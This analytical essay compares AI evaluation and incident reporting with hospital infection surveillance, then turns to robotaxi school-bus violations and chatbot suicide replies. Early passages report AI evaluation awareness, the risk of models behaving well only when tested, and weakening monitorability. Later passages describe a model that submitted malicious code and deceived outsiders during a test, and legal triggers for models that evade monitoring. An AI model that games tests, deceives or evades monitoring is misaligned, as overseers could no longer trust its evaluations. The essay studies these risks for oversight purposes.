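Anthropic does not treat good test results as proof of safety. Its *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or takes actions its developer did not intend, as "low rather than very low". The company changed the rating because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In November, Anthropic also rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as low, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

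Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report's case on misalignment for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they also judged that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

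METR agrees that the risk is low, mainly because models cannot yet do enough damage. If that is the reason, the risk will rise as models become more capable unless safeguards or training also improve. A lower failure rate in the sandbox test would be reassuring only if it also held outside the test.

The review was also narrower than an audit of hospital records. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed no conclusions in response to the company's comments. Anthropic was already assembling transcripts to share with METR in August, but this review did not use them. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

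### Staff habits and trained dispositions

Behaviour measured in hand-hygiene audits and AI tests can differ from ordinary behaviour, and changes in that gap over time can look like progress. The gap has different causes in the two settings. Hospital staff generally know that they should clean their hands, and an auditor's presence reminds them to do something that takes a few seconds. The effect of the reminder fades, and busy staff return to their habits. A model's tendencies come from its training, and every copy has them until the developer changes the model. Models do not tire as staff do, and testing alone does not improve them.

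Observation can still work as an intervention if a monitor blocks harmful actions, but the monitor must be able to recognise them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make harmful actions recognisable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Developers can also use failures found in tests to train the next model. If the training situations resemble real work, the better behaviour should carry over to that work. If they are easy to recognise as tests, the model may learn to behave well mainly in tests, much as ward staff can learn to recognise their auditors. The failure rate in the next system card would fall in either case.

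A test can still be useful even if the model often suspects it is being tested. Staff can usually see whether an auditor is on the ward, but a model has to guess from the task, and it may also suspect a test during real work. If Mythos 5.2 were equally suspicious in both settings, suspicion would not make it behave differently in tests than in real work. Anthropic encourages a related consistency in its document on how Claude should behave, which says that Claude may point out that it seems to be in a test but should act as if the consequences may be real. AISI's 96% figure covers only tests, so it cannot show whether Mythos 5.2 is less suspicious during real work.

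Developers can investigate this more directly than hospitals because they can run the same scenario a thousand times and compare the model's behaviour when it does and does not treat the situation as a test. A hospital cannot repeat the same encounter between a nurse and a patient that many times, with an auditor present for half of them. Publishing the developer's comparison next to the 3.1% would give readers an estimate of how much of the fall depends on the model treating the situation as a test.

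## Incident reports in hospitals and under AI law

Thousands of tests may not show a developer how a model fails in ordinary use. Most AI laws and databases rely on incident reports for that information. Hospitals have used incident reports alongside infection surveillance for decades, and US government inspectors have measured how much harm the reports miss.

### How much harm hospital reports miss

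Infection-control staff search for cases, but an incident report depends on someone on staff noticing a problem and filling in a form. The US health department inspector general's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) reproduces a typical report. A patient fell in a bathroom at 2.20 pm, and a staff member logged the fall five minutes later. All 189 hospitals surveyed had a general incident reporting system, and 98 also had a separate system for tracking infections.

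To find out what these systems missed, the inspectors needed an independent count, so they used patients' records, as the SENIC researchers had. Reviewers screened the records of 780 Medicare patients who had left hospital in October 2008, and doctors examined the 420 cases that raised suspicion. The doctors identified 302 events in which care had harmed a patient, whether or not anyone had made a mistake. The inspectors then asked the hospitals whether their systems had captured these events.

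Of the 293 events that hospitals gave information about, incident reports had captured 40, or 14%, including only 2 of the 18 that led to death or permanent disability. Staff had reported all five falls with injury but none of the 24 cases of patients receiving too much intravenous fluid. A fall is sudden and obvious, whereas excess fluid builds up gradually and can look like part of the illness. Managers told staff to report any harm but conceded that staff were often unsure what counted. They thought staff had probably not considered 62% of all the events reportable.

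The hospitals had captured only 4 of 25 infections, even though the inspectors accepted entries in infection-tracking logs as evidence. Surveillance evidently missed many of these infections too, perhaps because hospitals look for only certain types of infection on certain wards.

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in 2025, repeats the earlier study for 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. A quarter of Medicare patients had suffered harm, and better care could have prevented 43% of it. The table compares the two studies. Some of the figures for the later study come from Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

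| | October 2008 | October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm events with an answer from the hospital | 293 | 266 |
| Captured | 14% | 35% |
| Missed | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | – | 16% |
| Captured events that the hospital investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of 48 |
| Captured events that led to a change | 5 of 40 | 11 of 48 |

Out of every 100 harmful events in 2008, hospitals captured 14, investigated 10 and changed something after 2. In 2018 they captured 35. The inspectors had enough information to follow up only 48 of the 94 events captured that year, but if those were typical, hospitals investigated 12 out of every 100 harmful events and changed something after 8. Hospitals learned little from most of the harm they caused, though some events don't call for an investigation because they are known side effects of treatment the patient needed.

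Much of the improvement probably came from searching for harm rather than from staff reporting more of it. Reviews of medical records identified 54% of the captured events, and systems that monitor patients in real time identified 40%. Unless these categories overlap, staff reports account for at most 6%. Some of the rise may also come from a change in wording, because the inspectors asked about incident reporting systems in 2012 but about incident reporting "or other surveillance systems" in 2025.

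Hospitals also failed to pass on events they knew about and had a duty to report. Maxwell (2025), in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to outside bodies, and that hospitals had reported five. Nine of the 15 were infections that belonged in CDC's surveillance network, and hospitals had submitted four of them. One hospital left out a *C. difficile* infection because its staff believed the patient had arrived with it, although it had developed more than three days after admission. States received one of the eight reports they were due. Two of the missing reports concerned events that contributed to a patient's death.

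These numbers are small, but they suggest a risk in any law that lets the regulated organisation decide whether an event qualifies. They also include only events that the hospital had captured.

### Collecting reports and acting on them

In *The problem with incident reporting*, Macrae (2015) argues that healthcare copied the wrong part of aviation's system. In aviation, a report is meant to start an investigation. If someone finds a defective wire in one aircraft, airlines everywhere can check the same wire in theirs. Hospitals instead built large databases, and Macrae writes that "we collect too much and do too little." About a fifth of the 1.7 million reports in England's national system were of falls, which hospitals could have counted better in other ways.

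He also rejects using the number of reports to measure safety. Reports of a problem may fall because it is happening less often, because staff have stopped noticing it, or because they have grown tired of filling in forms. When managers draw attention to a problem, reports of it rise. The extra reports would distort a surveillance trend, but they give an investigator more examples to learn from.

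Macrae thinks hospitals should keep incident reports but use them to find new or emerging risks, and then investigate those risks properly. Hibbert, Healey and colleagues (2016), in *Patient safety's missing link*, similarly criticise health services for concentrating on reporting over responding, but consider large collections of reports uniquely placed to raise awareness of risks. One of Macrae's examples of successful learning is a 2008 alert about hydrogen peroxide in the water supply of dialysis patients, a problem that applying a case definition for central-line infections would not have found.

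Reports based on a fixed definition cover only the kinds of failure that someone has already thought of, and AI systems regularly fail in new ways. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) mentions a recognition system that mistook the text on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate, and fraudsters who used face-swapping software to get past a bank's identity checks. Developers could test for either problem once they knew about it. The strongest reason to collect AI incident reports is therefore to discover new kinds of failure, which does not require a complete count.

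### Reporting duties in the EU, California and New York

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They describe a reporting system by seven choices:

- its goal, which may be learning from failures or holding someone accountable
- who submits reports and who receives them
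- whether it covers safety, rights or security
- how close to harm an event must come before it counts
- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory
- who may know the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does afterwards

The main AI laws require developers or providers to report incidents to a public authority. Three of the four duties in the table already exist in law, and New York's begins on 1 January 2027.

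| | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | National authority, or the EU's AI Office for some providers | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office | Not required |
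| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual report by the office |

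The EU defines a serious incident by its results. An AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, and it may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. On paper, these rules link reports to corrections more firmly than most hospitals did in the inspectors'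 studies. But the provider has to judge whether its own product caused the harm, much as the hospital had to judge where the *C. difficile* infection began.

Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026, lists no change to that date. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the amendments postponed the obligations for those. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, the obligations now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses that the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Systems for sensitive uses that are on the market before December 2027 will be covered only if their providers substantially modify them later. Article 73 will probably produce few reports before the postponed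 obligations begin.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations as reasons for changing the rules. The AI Act also required guidance on reporting by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission (2025) still had only a draft that September.

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the amendments did not postpone it. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to track serious incidents and report them along with possible corrections. The law sets no number of days for reporting, but a voluntary code of practice allows 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

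California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four types of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm
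- a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Members of the public can also send reports to the Office of Emergency Services. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

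These triggers would miss some of the most informative failures. When Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an uninvolved developer's project during the cybersecurity test of July 2026, nobody was injured, and the model deceived outsiders, not Anthropic. California's law would therefore probably not have required a report, and the event may not have met the EU's definition either. The public knows about it because Anthropic and AISI chose to publish their investigations. Wei and Heim call such events near misses, and aviation's reporting systems actively collect reports of them.

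### Databases, hospital AI errors and international alerts

Other schemes do not depend on a legal duty. McGregor began building the AI Incident Database in late 2018, with help from the Partnership on AI. A non-profit he co-founded, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. Anyone can submit an incident, and editors decide what to include. Wei and Heim note that most of its top contributors come from civil society rather than AI companies. Its entries often lack the technical information an engineer would need to prevent a repeat. One way to test the database's coverage is to compare its entries on robotaxi collisions with official records.

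Eight years later, McGregor writes that companies and governments are not running their own connected databases in the way he had hoped. He blames liability for companies' inaction and politics for that of governments, which find it easier to collect reports of security flaws than evidence that could be used to sue powerful firms. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define the main terms and open a path to federal incident reporting.

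The OECD's common reporting framework, which draws on the database, uses 29 criteria to standardise what a report contains. It gives countries and companies a shared vocabulary but does not require anyone to report. The European Commission's draft guidance is meant to align with it where possible.

In August 2026, ECRI, an American patient-safety non-profit, asked doctors and hospitals across the country to report errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI in patient care. The request expanded a reporting network that dates from 1972, according to AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care*. Reporting is free and confidential. Clinical and engineering experts investigate and follow up with the person who reported the problem. If they find a safety risk, they send a hazard report to manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators.

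ECRI also surveyed 124 people responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Nearly a third had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9%, or about 11 people, knew of an AI error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These are shares of respondents, not of AI outputs, so they do not give an error rate. Staff also could not report errors they did not notice.

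Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. The signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents, but the text sets no deadlines, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

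### Missing exposure data and weak feedback

Infection surveillance has to complete a five-link loop. By comparison, most of these schemes define a failure and name someone to receive the report, but few include a search for unreported failures, and none requires a count of how often people used the system. Wei and Heim's seven design choices don't include this measure of exposure either. Leaving it out makes sense for a system meant to find new problems, but it makes it hard to tell whether failures are becoming rarer.

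Suppose that one developer reports 6 serious incidents in a year and another reports 2. If people had 3 billion conversations with the first developer's model and 200 million with the second's, the rates are

6 ÷ 3 = 2 per billion and 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 per billion.

The developer with 2 reports has five times as many reports per conversation as the developer with 6. A regulator couldn't calculate these rates without the number of conversations for each developer. Even then, comparing the rates would be fair only if both developers noticed and reported the same share of their incidents.

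| Scheme | How failures come to light | What other developers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Provider or user becomes aware | Nothing required |
| Article 55 | Provider keeps track of incidents | Nothing required |
| SB 53 | Developer discovers them or the public reports them | Anonymised annual summary |
| RAISE Act | Developer discovers them | Annual report |
| OECD framework | Depends on who adopts it | Depends on who adopts it |
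| AI Incident Database | Public submissions, reviewed by editors | Public entries |
| ECRI | Doctors and hospitals report them | Hazard reports to manufacturers when experts find a risk |
| Paris Call | Signatories notice them | Alerts between signatories, with no deadline |

Article 72 of the EU AI Act comes closer to surveillance. It requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. A provider could use this data to calculate a failure rate, but the article does not require it to publish the rate or share what it has learned with competitors.

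California's and New York's annual reports will give developers some feedback, though perhaps too late and in too little detail. For example, a summary might mention that two models evaded monitoring last year but leave out how they did it, so an engineer could not check another model for the same weakness. ECRI's hazard reports are much closer to what Macrae means by learning, because an expert has investigated the problem and the warning goes to people who can fix it. The Paris Call could do something similar for developers if its signatories include technical details and send the alerts promptly.

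### Confidential and public reporting

People report more honestly when a report cannot hurt them, which is a strong argument for confidential reporting. McGregor points out that a company's careful account of how its product harmed someone is also useful evidence for a lawsuit. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were waiting on the outcome. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. He thinks governments should start with security incidents, where confidential sharing is already familiar.

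A narrow scope also makes reports easier to act on. According to Macrae, airline safety investigators worry about receiving too many reports, because routine ones can hide an important signal. The English reports of falls suggest they are right to worry. If every wrong chatbot answer counted as an incident, no authority could investigate more than a tiny fraction of them.

But if lessons stay inside one company, its competitors can make the same mistake, which is the problem McGregor set up his database to solve. Developers also lack some of the information, since a developer may have the conversation while only a hospital knows that the patient later became ill, and only a family knows that a relative followed the advice. Wei and Heim argue for broad coverage using the example of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. One study estimated that 91% of these collisions reached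 the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that duplicated reports from other sources.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining compulsory, voluntary and public reporting, with an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. CSET argues that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. The inspectors' findings suggest that compulsory reporting alone is not enough either, since hospitals reported only a third of the captured events they were required to report. Reports from patients or the public could reveal some of the rest.

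In the United States, most studies with a comparison group found that publishing infection rates or penalising hospitals did little to reduce infections, so AI regulators should not expect much from public embarrassment alone. But those studies tested only whether publicity makes hospitals try harder to prevent a familiar problem. The better argument for making AI incidents public is that a published account of an unfamiliar failure may help other organisations avoid it, which the studies did not test.

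Wei and Heim found that incident reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability well, because the two goals call for opposite designs. Developers will hesitate to volunteer reports of near misses to an agency that can fine them. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems. One could take voluntary, confidential reports from developers and staff, and another could take complaints from the public and pass them to a regulator that can audit companies. The confidential system could still publish its findings without naming the company, if it explained the failure in enough detail for other developers to test for it.

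## Robotaxi collisions and repeated traffic violations

Self-driving cars are the main exception to the lack of exposure data on AI. Companies that test them in California must report their collisions and the distance their vehicles drive, so anyone can calculate a collision rate per mile, much as hospitals calculate infections per 1,000 catheter-days.

### Collision reports in California and at federal level

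California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gives companies ten days to report a collision. It also requires a yearly total of the miles their vehicles drove autonomously, and can penalise companies that do not comply. As in American hospitals, the organisation responsible for the failure does the reporting. But a collision is much easier to recognise than a central-line infection, and often someone outside the company knows about it too.

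A federal order, Standing General Order 2021-01, also requires companies to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car-safety regulator. In January 2026, a robotaxi operated by Waymo, an Alphabet company, struck a child who had run into the street near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to the agency.

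Both systems cover crashes, so a company may not have to report to either agency when its robotaxi breaks a traffic law without hitting anything.

### Press reports compared with official records

The AI Incident Database takes its entries on self-driving cars from press coverage, and these can be checked against the California DMV's collision records. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two sources from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most 4 incidents in any month, while the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions.

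The monthly figures had a correlation of 0.123, so one series accounted for only about 1.5% of the variation in the other (0.123² ≈ 0.015). Late press coverage does not explain the mismatch, because when Abraham and colleagues shifted one series by up to six months in either direction, the correlation never rose above 0.199 and was never statistically significant.

They also sorted each month into one of six phases, an idea they took from epidemic surveillance:

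- no evidenced occurrence
- rare occurrence
- rapid expansion, without effective controls
- endemic and unmitigated, meaning a persistently high rate
- endemic and mitigated
- rare and mitigated

The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months. Some matches would occur by luck, and Abraham and colleagues put the agreement expected by chance at 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

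(0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.056 ÷ 0.903 ≈ 0.062.

The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months analyzed. (The paper's dates span only 74 months, and it does not explain the discrepancy.) The DMV's series was never in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase, so the sources could not agree in any of those 46 months. Agreement was weak even in the other 39 months, when the press had something to report. The sources agreed in 13 of them, or 33%, compared with about 21% expected by chance.

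The database and the DMV's records cover different incidents, so the low agreement does not mean that the database's entries are wrong. A minor bump in San Francisco belongs in the DMV's records, but newspapers will rarely report it. The database also includes crashes of Teslas with a human supervising and a few incidents outside California. Still, a regulator who used press reports to judge whether collisions were increasing would have learned almost nothing. A statistical search for abrupt changes found five in the official series, and only two of them appeared in the database.

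### Whether more driving explains the number of incidents

Abraham and colleagues used California's mileage data for December 2020 to November 2024 to separate changes in risk from growth in driving. The number of incidents barely changed, while incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 each month. They attribute the number of incidents to growth in driving rather than increasing risk.

The fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a trend at least this steep, up or down, about 27% of the time. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from a monthly fall of about 0.065 to a monthly rise of about 0.02, so the rate could have been falling, steady or rising.

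The conclusion is also weak because the number of incidents did not rise over these four years, so there was no increase to attribute to extra driving. If driving grew while incidents stayed level, the natural interpretation is that incidents per mile fell, but the test could not confirm that decline. The mix of companies also changed when Cruise, Waymo's main competitor in California, stopped operating there after an incident in October 2023. Its departure could have changed the average rate even if no company's vehicles improved.

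### Expert readings of the same reports

Abraham and colleagues argue that statistics alone are not enough to judge risk from press reports, and that people who know the industry should interpret the reports. They demonstrated this by reading the database's reports without the DMV's records. They set aside the Tesla crashes, focused on California and identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, an incident in June 2022 that showed Cruise had begun operating there, and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023.

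The paper calls this reading of the press reports a success because it identified two of the most important shifts in the official series. But the official shifts nearest to the two Cruise events came six months and two months before them, in December 2021 and August 2023, and the paper sets no rule for how close a match must be. The team that read the press reports had also analysed the DMV's data and knew the industry's history. A stronger test would give the reports to an independent panel without access to the official records.

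Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their reading detects changes in how many vehicles are on the road, not in how safely they drive. To infer safety from the number of vehicles, they assume that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, so that risk depends mainly on miles driven. Companies may well try to avoid this, but in 2025 a routine Waymo software update made its vehicles worse at waiting for school buses.

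### Who found the school-bus violations

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo vehicle stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) lists one known incident, from a media report, and none from the manufacturer. The agency thought earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's vehicles were driving about two million miles a week.

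The most systematic count came from the Austin Independent School District (ISD) in Texas, which put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The cameras automatically send footage of possible violations to a contractor, whose staff discard the doubtful cases, and school police then decide whether to mail a citation to the vehicle's owner (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*).

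Camera monitoring of school buses resembles infection surveillance more closely than crash reporting does. The cameras detect violations as the law defines them, so nobody has to file a report and Waymo has no say in what counts. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, lists 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week.

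Illegal passes are also frequent enough to be a useful process measure, like missed hand cleaning. None of those in Austin led to a collision. According to NHTSA, vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses nationwide between 2014 and 2023. That is fewer than four deaths a year, so it would take far too long to learn from deaths whether one company's vehicles had improved.

Waymo's own monitoring also detected the problem, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company filed. The report dates the first known event to 22 September, the day of the Atlanta incident. In October Waymo's engineers were already analysing an increase in such passes.

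### The software fault and its correction

The fault came from a conflict between two rules in Waymo's software, which require vehicles to stop for school buses and to avoid blocking them. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software could wrongly classify a vehicle waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the vehicle could move off while the stop arm was still out.

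On 30 October Waymo decided to correct the fault immediately rather than wait for its next regular release. It installed the new software on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December it decided to issue a recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles but required no further work because they already had the update.

Installing the fix took 12 days, far less time than a hospital needs to change its staff's habits. But the August release had spread the fault through the same fleet almost as fast, whereas a new bad habit can't spread to every nurse in a hospital within a few weeks.

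School district officials asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when buses pick up and drop off children, but Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall, it said it believed its recent fixes had been sufficient.

### Violations after the update

In its letter, the district says that five of the 19 passes happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, and concludes that the updates were not working. But the district filmed all 19 by 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Waymo did not finish installing the software until 17 November. Some or all of the five vehicles may still have had the old version. The five passes show that Waymo's assurance was premature, but they are weak evidence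 about whether the completed update worked.

Later cases of robotaxis passing stopped school buses are better evidence. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* describes one on 1 December, when the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. In early December, Waymo and the school district tested two robotaxis with seven buses for four hours. More violations followed on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 and 14 January.

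The table compares these six passes with the 19 before the update was complete. The last row assumes that school holidays took up about three weeks of the later period.

| Period | Passes in Austin | Weeks | Passes per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 14 November 2025 | 19 | 12.6 | 1.5 |
| 18 November 2025 to 14 January 2026 | 6 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| The later period without holidays | 6 | 5.3 | 1.1 |

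The rate halved when measured over all calendar weeks, but fell by about a quarter when measured only over weeks when school buses were running. At the old rate, the district would have expected eight passes in 5.3 weeks, and chance alone would produce six or fewer about three times in ten. The early figures from Austin therefore cannot show whether the update reduced violations, although they show that it did not end them.

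### A different cause in January

The November update was not designed to address the cause of the 12 January pass. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo vehicle was the first to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus while its stop arms were out.

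Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop, so human drivers were breaking the law too. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. If the wrong answer was decisive, Waymo would need to change what its assistants can see or how they work, which is more like retraining hospital staff than updating software.

Even the earlier passes may not all have had the same cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the recalled fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, whereas the district counted 19 passes from 19 August. The others may have involved a different fault, or Waymo may not have matched every pass to a citation. A count of illegal passes includes every cause, much as a central-line infection rate includes infections from both contaminated hubs and badly cleaned skin. The count can therefore stay high after a company has fully corrected one cause.

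### The federal recall query of November 2026

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports that another Waymo vehicle illegally passed an Austin school bus on 25 March 2026 and that the NTSB added the case to its investigation. In November NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the update.

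This proves that the failure continued, but not that the update had no effect. The fault was widespread for only about two months before the update was complete, while NHTSA may have collected later incidents over a much longer period. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those two months and 24 in the following year. Most would have come after the update, even though the rate had fallen from 10 a month to 2. Waymo may also have been driving more after the update, and an investigation gives people more reason to look for incidents.

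Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA's total is confidential, so nobody outside the agency and the company can do this calculation with real figures. Unlike the incidents in NHTSA's count, most of the Austin passes described here happened before the update was complete, with 19 before and 7 afterwards. NHTSA's count therefore probably includes many incidents in other cities, or incidents that never led to a citation.

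Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. In Austin, where every bus had cameras, several months without a citation would be encouraging, even allowing for the summer holidays. Elsewhere it would be weaker evidence of improvement, because a vehicle can pass a bus without anyone recording it.

### Violations per encounter with a school bus

Waymo and the school district both compare robotaxis unfairly with human drivers. The district's assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, told FOX 7 that about 98% of the drivers cited in the autumn had not received a second citation, whereas Waymo had 24 citations. But a fleet meets far more school buses than one driver does, so it has many more chances to reoffend. Waymo replied that its vehicles have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks, but that figure doesn't measure how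 often they illegally pass school buses.

A better measure would be the number of illegal passes divided by the number of stopped school buses the vehicles encountered. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) defines the failure and asks Waymo how many times it occurred, how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, and which software version was running in each incident. With complete answers, including figures for the months after the update, the agency could calculate a failure rate for each version, even though the incidents involved no crash and so fell outside the crash-reporting order.

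### Outside detection without a comparison group

The Austin cameras gave the public an independent check on a claimed fix, which a company's own monitoring cannot provide. Without them, people in Austin would have had little except Waymo's letter of 5 November by which to judge the fix. The district's count also reached NHTSA within days. On 24 November the head of the agency's defects office cited the 19 passes in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), and asked whether Waymo planned a recall. Waymo decided to issue one eight days later.

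The sequence of events suggests that outside pressure contributed to the recall, but not that it led to the software update. Waymo had chosen to install the update on 30 October, after its own monitoring, the press report from Atlanta and the start of NHTSA's investigation. It might have acted just as quickly with only its own data. No similar fleet had the same fault without cameras, citations or an investigation, so there is nothing to compare Waymo's response with.

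Testing whether the update worked would be easier. Waymo installed it in stages, so for 12 days only some vehicles had the new software. If the company had chosen the order at random, it could have compared illegal passes per encounter between updated and non-updated vehicles, as in a stepped-wedge trial. At 1.5 passes a week, the Austin cameras would have recorded only two or three in those 12 days, too few to detect a difference. Waymo would have needed either data from its whole fleet or a slower rollout, which would have left the fault in some vehicles for longer.

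## Chatbot replies to users at risk of suicide

Conversations with chatbots about suicide usually have no witness, unlike robotaxis' traffic violations, which cameras and bystanders can record. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. If a chatbot replies badly to someone in that position, the user may not recognise the failure, and nobody else is likely to learn of it unless relatives later read the messages.

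Incident databases therefore contain very few such cases. For *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, Isaak Mengesha and colleagues searched two databases for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. After removing duplicates and general news stories, they found one individual case from 2024 and three from 2025 in the OECD's monitor. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but only six of the 12 were about individual people. The same paper estimates that chatbots gave millions of undesired replies in each year. Only the companies that run the chatbots can search for the replies missing from the databases.

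### How OpenAI finds and grades the conversations

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in spring 2025, investigators at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, looked for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress.

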